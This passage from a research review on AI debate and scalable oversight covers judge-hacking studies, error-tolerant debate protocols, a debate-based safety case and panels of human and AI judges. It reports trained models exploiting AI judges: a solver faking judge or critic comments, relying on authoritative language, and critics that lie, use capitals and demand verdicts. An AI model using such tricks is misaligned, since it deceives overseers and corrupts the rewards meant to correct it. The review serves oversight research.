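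| Speaking order affects the verdict | The same side wins less often when the two speakers swap places |
| Too few judges | Splitting the judges into two random halves gives different scores for the same transcripts |
| Too few questions | Removing one or two questions changes the estimated effect of quality |
| Quality labels record the experimenters' own opinions | Raters with opposing views disagree about the labels, and "good" cases do better only with judges who share the experimenters' views |

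## What happens when debaters are trained to win over one judge?

A judge who assesses argument quality well on scripted transcripts may do badly once AI systems have trained on that judge's verdicts. Training makes winning arguments more common, including those that win only because the judge keeps making the same mistake.

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers when debaters defend them in ordinary ways, but 70% when they use one particular approach. At first, only 1% of arguments for wrong answers use it. If each round of training makes every approach more common in proportion to how often it wins, the share $s_n$ that uses this one after $n$ rounds is given by

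$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.20}\right)^n.$$

After four rounds, the share is 60% and the judge accepts half of all wrong answers. After eight, the share is over 99% and the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers. A test before training would have put the judge's error rate on wrong answers at 20.5%, and nobody would have noticed the extra half a point. Average accuracy on ordinary transcripts can therefore greatly overstate how reliable a judge will be as a source of reward.

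### Judges that look alike before training

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect without debate. Two small language models learned to solve school maths problems, and their reward was an AI judge's opinion of whether each solution was correct. The judge saw the solution but not the right answer, and it did not change during training.

One solution worked out correctly that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest of the Qwen judges accepted it. The table shows what happened to the smaller model, which solved 33% of test problems before training, under four of the judges:

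| Judge | Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one, before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

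For each judge, Wang set the pass mark at the score that 80% of right answers reached before training. The larger OLMo judge and the Llama judge were almost equally good at that point, yet after training, the model trained on the OLMo judge's verdicts was nine points less accurate than the one trained on the Llama judge's. A developer who compared the judges only on ordinary answers would have had little reason to prefer either.

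Across all twelve combinations of model and judge, judges that were better before training tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Twelve combinations were too few to tell whether the judge's ability mattered more than the gap in ability between judge and model.

As a check, Wang also rewarded the models directly for right answers. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, while no judge's verdicts produced a clear gain. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence against them. But its accuracy hardly changed with correct rewards, so its collapse to 2% is better evidence against a judge. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on its own verdicts fails for a similar reason: a verdict on an answer may not reflect whether the answer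 is right.

### Adding an opponent

An opponent could make a judge's mistakes less useful to a debater by pointing them out. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had not significantly done. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, half of which were wrong answers. Because the model never chooses its answer, this design can test whether training leads to better verdicts, but not whether it teaches the model to give better answers.

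In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its own solution to a competition maths problem, and another copy criticised it. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of people. Here the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read both the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

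For comparison, the solver was also trained without a critic on the same judge's verdicts. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It came to rely on authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

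With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and the solver stayed close to its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone and 77.3% for one rewarded directly for right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, based on a two-point difference. They concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. Stability after the peak matters more in practice, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on tasks with no answer key and so can't stop training at the right moment.

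Some of that stability might come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, since the solver plateaued about 40% of the way through and stayed there. Training the solver alone at the lower rate would test this directly.

Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The judge's verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. With a reply, the solver became almost as accurate under the weaker judge as it had under the stronger judge without one.

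Asking the judge which of two solutions was better, a common way of collecting human feedback, did not help. The solver learned to exploit those comparisons even faster than it had exploited verdicts on single solutions.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest why training finds a judge's weaknesses so easily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, rewards for right answers carried over poorly to new problems, but rewards from the judge carried over much better. This may be because debaters can use a judge's mistake on nearly every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

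### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the same experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have prevented the critic from explaining some subtle errors.

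Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The researchers prompted one critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws, and another to make the strongest case against the solution. By the end of training, the first critic rarely conceded and behaved just like the second. Both pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer, so the critic's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible. But they admit that many of the critic's attempts to sway the judge were superficial, such as using capital letters and demanding a particular verdict.

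Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by another team, whose critic learned to win with spurious criticisms even though the solver became more accurate. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 70% of a solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 77% of the time. Now suppose the critic learns to make every solution look bad, and the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Only 43% of verdicts are correct, but a right answer is ten times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for finding right answers.

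The verdicts in this example could still serve as a training reward, but not as answers to questions. If the critic won every time, the verdicts would be useless for training too, because right and wrong answers would earn the same reward. This is probably close to what happened in the runs where accuracy collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the choice of problems. The other team's models could already solve and judge most of its easier problem set, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). Their own problems left more room for improvement, so they didn't need to restrict the solver. But the word limit on critics probably matters at least as much, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also learned to exploit the judge when it had no such limit.

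Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether better critics would solve the problem. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the right answers. When they rewarded the critic for identifying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, even though it had the capacity to recognise the truth. They suspect this was because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

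### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Word limits remedy a weakness the researchers had already noticed. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving considers how a debate could take into account human errors that nobody has identified.

He starts with an idealised procedure that breaks a question into smaller and smaller ones and asks a person the question at the end of every branch. This would take far too long, so debate follows only the branches that matter to the dispute. But if people are consistently wrong about some of the small questions, even the full procedure may give a bad answer, and a debate that perfectly imitates it will give the same one.

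Irving's proposal is to assume that such errors are rare without assuming anything about where they are. If $x$ is a question from some distribution $\mu$ and $H(x)$ is the person's answer, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction, such as 1%.

Alice defends a claim in the debate and Bob attacks it. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the human answers being right in any set of that size. If both sides have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

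For example, Alice might claim that a program never deletes a user's files, with her whole case resting on one person's opinion that a particular function is harmless. Bob can reject that opinion and win, even if it is correct. The rule protects the verdict by throwing out fragile arguments, including some sound ones.

Bob couldn't write out his whole set in advance, because there are too many possible questions. Irving therefore adapts the cross-examination idea from the earlier debate experiments. The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks the copy whether to reject each answer. It also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy may need to have thought through a great deal before the debate begins.

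It is harder to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter. If trained debaters learn to steer half their debates to questions in that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Developers can run debates to see which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong, even though they may be strange questions that nobody would normally ask.

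### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Many of the questions developers would ask people have no known answers, so no experiment can directly measure how often people get them wrong.

Irving replied that, for some questions, developers could give expert teams more time to reach more accurate answers, which would help estimate the error rate. Alternatively, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It sets the allowance by how cautious the system can be while still doing useful work, and that allowance might be well below the rate at which people actually make mistakes.

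Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's rule. Bob's allowance is a share of all possible questions, and any one debate concerns a tiny part of them, so even if he could reject only one question in a million, that might cover every answer relevant to Alice's claim. Dai asked whether Bob chooses which questions to reject after seeing the question under debate, which he does in the version with a saved copy. Irving's reply did not address this objection. It is more a problem for the method's usefulness than for its safety, because Bob would defeat true claims along with false ones.

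Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that human errors depend on more than the question. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a particular direction. A debater might therefore lead a judge to get a question wrong that they would normally answer correctly, and an error rate measured under ordinary conditions would not include such errors.

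### Human error in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much would depend on the quality of human judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results.

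The argument has four main steps. Training must teach the system to play the debate game close to optimally, the game must reward correct answers, the system must stay about as honest after training, and the company must be able to tolerate the remaining errors. Human judges matter mainly to the second step.

Buhl and colleagues expect to use a model that imitates human judges, since people couldn't judge every debate. Systematic errors could then come from people being wrong or from the model imitating them badly. If people are wrong about 2% of the questions that arise in debates, and the model disagrees with people on 3%, the model could be wrong on as many as 5%. Improving the imitation would reduce only the 3%, because even a perfect imitation would copy every mistake that people share.

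Trial debates on subjects such as mathematics could help measure human error, because researchers can check the verdicts. But judges may make different mistakes on questions with no checkable answers, where researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

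They choose a setting that makes the problem somewhat easier. The system works in an isolated data centre that regularly resets, and it answers questions about AI research that don't call for value judgements. They also assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, since nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss. If a system takes 10,000 actions between rounds of retraining and gets 0.1% of them wrong, it could make ten harmful moves that work together, and the company would need to show that it could withstand all ten.

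The sketch relies on a protocol called prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives a probability for each. The protocol is meant to stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. It works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer, a condition called stability. UK AISI's agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes experiments on how small changes affect debates involving people. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on that question.

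*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calculates how sensitive arguments would affect the chance of catching a wrong answer under another protocol. It measures sensitivity with a number $\rho$, roughly how many separate changes to the subclaims would each reverse the conclusion. If the argument has $d$ levels of subclaims, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=2$ and five levels, that probability is 1 in 32, so a developer would need about 95 independent debates for a 95% chance of catching the wrong answer.

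A debate protocol's good theoretical properties may not hold after training either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with prover–estimator debate on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They describe the experiment as a study of misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### From AI judges to people

All of these training experiments used AI judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that human judging is impractical for long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. Even short answers would take people a long time to judge. Wang's models produced 64 answers at each training step, so a run of 150 steps needed 9,600 verdicts. At ten minutes each, a person would need 1,600 hours.

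Some of what fooled the AI judges would probably not fool people, who are unlikely to mistake a solver's text for their own earlier comment. Confident language and arguments too long to check are more worrying, because both can fool people too. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters were similar kinds of model, and that people overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

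The incentive does carry over. It exists whenever some arguments win more often than they should, even if the debater knows nothing about human psychology. A false belief that many judges share is enough to create it, as it would be with the judges who held a false belief at the start of Carro and colleagues' experiment.

Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback without debate can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong. An opponent might reduce this problem for human judges, as it did for the AI judge. The maths experiments can't establish that, because a sound objection to a calculation is easier to recognise than one on a question involving people's values or long-held beliefs.

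Debaters may be trained mostly on verdicts from models that imitate human judges. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a research project, aims to build such models for evaluating and training debaters. One of its tests moves an advantage from one side of a debate to the other to see whether the winner changes. A model that closely reproduces people's reactions could help researchers find human biases before training begins, but debaters trained against it would also learn to exploit those biases.

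Researchers could check for this by saving debates from several stages of training and showing them to people whose verdicts were not used in training, much as Khan and colleagues tried their debates on unfamiliar AI judges. If only the training judge became less accurate on later debates, the debaters would have learned to exploit something peculiar to that judge. If the new judges became less accurate too, the debaters would have found an error that people share, and replacing the judge would not help.

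## Do panels or AI judges make the verdict less dependent on the individual?

If debaters can learn to exploit one judge's mistakes, developers could take a majority vote among several people, or replace people with AI models, which cost less and can judge far more debates. A vote reduces the effect of mistakes that judges make independently, but it can make a mistake they share even more likely to decide the verdict. AI judges also make mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

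### What a majority vote can do

Suppose three judges each have a probability $p$ of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

A majority vote makes a panel more accurate than its members if each is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict together 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the panel is right 35.2% of the time. With seven judges, the figures are 71.0% and 29.0%.

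Real judges do better on some questions than on others. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions. The remaining third play on a common false belief, and there each judge is right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a larger panel now helps much less:

| Judges on the panel | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions that play on the false belief | Right overall | Chance that two such panels disagree |
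|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 63% | 19% |
| 7 | 97% | 3% | 66% | 6% |

Going from one judge to seven nearly eliminates evaluator dependence but raises accuracy by only six points. Adding more judges can never raise accuracy above 67%, because a very large panel gets every question in the third column wrong.

Looking for split votes would not reveal those questions either. When three of these judges agree, they are right 66% of the time, and when they split, the majority is right 60% of the time. If the judges had been equally likely to be right on every question, a unanimous verdict would have been right 77% of the time.

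### Votes reconstructed from separate judges

Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting from individual answers. In three of their experiments, a total of 324 people read a debate and then answered alone. The researchers sorted 216 of them into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With confidence-weighted voting, in which a more confident judge counts for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, but they include the benefit that each member got from reading the debate. Comparing the groups with single judges after a debate is a fairer way to measure what voting added. The 324 people were right 58.6% of the time, so majority voting added about four percentage points and confidence-weighted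 voting about seven.

The four-point gain matches what the formula predicts for judges of that accuracy. However, with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the data are also consistent with no gain. Confidence weighting beat an ordinary majority by two groups, 47 to 45.

Weighting votes by confidence can help only if confident judges are right more often. These judges were more accurate when they were more confident, but if debaters learned to make judges confident in a wrong answer, those judges' votes would count more.

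After the debate, an ordinary majority vote was right in 30 of the 36 groups where most members had held the true general belief beforehand, and in 15 of the 36 where most had held the false one, a gap of 42 percentage points. Among the 324 people judging alone, the gap between grounded and erroneous judges was 26 points. Voting may therefore have made the verdict depend less on any one person but more on which belief most of the group held.

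### People who discussed the debate

In a discussion, unlike a vote, a judge who noticed a flaw can explain it to the others. Carro and colleagues tested discussion with 127 people who had each read a debate and answered alone. The participants met in small online chat rooms for three to ten minutes, where one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. Each person then answered again, without having to agree with the group.

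Reading the debate had raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion, it was 62.2%. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. The discussion still raised average confidence by about five points.

Another 105 people each discussed their debate with two AI models that the researchers had told to argue for opposite answers, so the discussion was more like a second debate than a conversation among judges. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people, which could easily be due to chance.

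These discussions were short, and everyone in them had read the same transcript. If the transcript doesn't contain the fact that would settle the question, a group whose members all know little about the topic is unlikely to supply it.

### Panels of AI judges

The same researchers assembled panels of three and seven AI judges and instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest, so overall accuracy near 50% mostly results from the design. The changes in accuracy and the differences between panels with a true and a false majority are more useful.

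In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. When two of three copies held the false belief, their majority vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. When four of seven held it, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 20.7%. Adding more copies of the same model hardly improved the panel's ability to correct itself.

Diverse panels drew their judges from five models and also gave each one a made-up demographic profile. Discussion helped these panels when they had seven members:

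| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The six-point rise in the last row is statistically significant, and the changes from discussion in the other rows are not. But half of that rise only reversed a drop during the debate. Because the diverse panels varied both the models and the profiles, the experiment can't show which of these helped.

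Carro and colleagues trace the difference to conformity. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. In uniform panels of seven, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5% of cases) than a wrong one (8.6%). In diverse panels of seven, the pattern reversed, with figures of 11.1% and 27.8%.

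Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies had to reach a consensus. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the drop.

### One AI judge in place of a person

A developer who replaces people with one AI model gets a more consistent judge, but has to decide which model. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight. They tested each with no assigned belief and again with an instruction to hold the false general belief:

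| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned the false belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
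| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
| People, with their own beliefs | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

When assigned no belief, most of the models were more accurate than people after reading a debate, but they had already been far more accurate before it. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they evaluate arguments. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading a debate, and only Gemma got significantly worse.

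The last column has a different problem. The researchers told the models to respond authentically from their assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debaters gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have understood the debate but followed the first instruction.

The three smallest models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Showing a model each debate in both orders stops this from favouring one side on average, but it requires twice as many judgments and leaves open which verdict to believe when the two differ.

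### Does a persona copy a person's mistakes?

Giving AI judges personas, descriptions of people to imitate, might bring back the variety that a single model lacks. Rahman and colleagues built a persona for each person in their COVID-19 experiment, using that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus. GPT-4o then judged debates in the role of each person.

These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, which they could not do with people. This made little difference, since accuracy was still 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the persona.

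Rahman and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI. But these judges scored eight points higher than people, which suggests that they did not make people's mistakes, as a faithful imitation should. Nor did personas bring GPT-4o's verdicts closer to those of individual people. After debates, it gave the same verdict as the person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

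If the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same set of verdicts, it is possible to work out how many mistakes the judges shared. People were wrong 29.9% of the time and persona judges 22.7%. They disagreed 33.9% of the time, and on a true-or-false question exactly one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Both were therefore wrong in

$$\frac{29.9\%+22.7\%-33.9\%}{2}\approx 9.4\%$$

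of cases. This means the persona judge repeated about 31% of the people's mistakes. The same calculation for GPT-4o without a persona gives 47%. On these figures, the personas made the model more accurate and a worse copy of the people it was meant to imitate.

In consultancies, personas raised the model's agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. It is unclear why they helped there but not in debates.

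In Carro and colleagues' experiments, assigned beliefs affected AI judges more than people's own beliefs affected human judges. Before a debate, the models' answers to specific questions matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own general beliefs 67% of the time. In chat rooms that combined people and AI models, the accuracy gap between judges with true and false beliefs was 27 to 32 points for people and 62 to 66 points for the models.

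Neither study supports using a persona to predict how a particular kind of person would judge a debate. A persona can match people's average accuracy while being wrong about different claims, so a researcher would first need to check whether the persona and the person make the same mistakes.

### AI judges that reward agreement

People give higher ratings to arguments they agree with, and AI judges do too. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some were single sentences with no supporting reasons. One model gave a 1 to "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and a 6 to the same sentence with "cannot". Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither offers any argument.

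All 15 models showed this bias. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, but none removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. In 88% of the inflated ratings they analysed, the model identified the lack of evidence but still rated the sentence highly.

The same bias appeared when models scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure. On harmful claims, the debater arguing the true side scored 2.2 points higher on average with Gemma 2 9B as judge and 0.4 points higher with OLMo 3 7B. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning increased this gap to 2.9 points.

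A debate judge's job is to find the right answer, so favouring the true side isn't necessarily a fault. A judge who knows that bleach cures nothing should say so, however well the other side argues. The danger is that a judge who holds a false belief would favour it in the same way.

To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person named Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts about him to know, and trained copies of OLMo on documents about him. After training on about 1,000 documents that praised him, the model's rating of the unsupported claim that he was honest rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. The results show that a belief can change the ratings without being true, though these examples are extreme and the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

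Developers train many models on similar data, which limits how much a panel of different models can help. Models from different companies may share a false belief, and a vote among them would then look like independent confirmation of it.

### When a debate helps a weaker AI judge

In the story-reading experiments, debate could help a judge by supplying quotations from a text the judge couldn't see. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and programming. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did little better on these tasks than asking the judge directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

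*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, using the problem, the solution and the arguments. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

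The researchers tested five pairs of models. With three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 points, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. One of these gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. With the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

Two things distinguished the successful pairs. First, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was from the solution alone. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that wasn't enough for success. Second, the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge has to work through what the program does with an empty list.

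In the successful pairs, judges checked for themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. That judge seems to have decided whether to believe the critic instead of examining its argument, as people can do when they defer to an expert.

The three successful pairs met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the results can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs also consisted of the most capable models. Still, a developer can measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a judge.

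Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges gave the same verdict with and without further rounds of argument in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, which suggests the judges needed an independent check more than extra argument.

### What each remedy costs

A panel of people reduces chance errors and the influence of any one person's tastes, but each member adds to the cost. Judging one of Wang's training runs would take one person about 1,600 hours. Carro and colleagues paid people roughly £17 an hour to judge debates. At that rate, one judge would cost about £27,000 and a panel of three about £81,000.

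Who is on a panel matters more for reducing a shared error than how many people are on it. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, erroneous judges were right about 44% of the time after a debate, and grounded judges about 70%. If their mistakes were otherwise independent, a majority of three erroneous judges would be right 42% of the time, and a majority of seven only 38%. Replacing one of the three with a grounded judge would raise accuracy to 54%. But a developer has to know which beliefs matter before recruiting people who differ on them, and on a hard question may not know which belief is true.

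AI judges cost much less per verdict, and running the same model each time removes differences between individuals, but any error the model makes then applies to every debate. Mixing models reduces errors specific to one model. In the diverse panels of seven, each judge gave a verdict and then took part in three rounds of discussion, so every debate needed 28 responses instead of the one a single judge would need. A critic adds only one statement, which can correct an error that all the judges would otherwise share, provided the critic doesn't share it too.

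Panels might also make judge hacking harder, because an argument that exploits one judge's quirk wins only one vote out of three. But an argument that appeals to a belief all three share still wins every vote, so training against a panel would push debaters towards the errors its members have in common. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for assigned answers and had no chance to learn what persuaded a particular panel, so the results don't show how well a panel would resist debaters trained against it.
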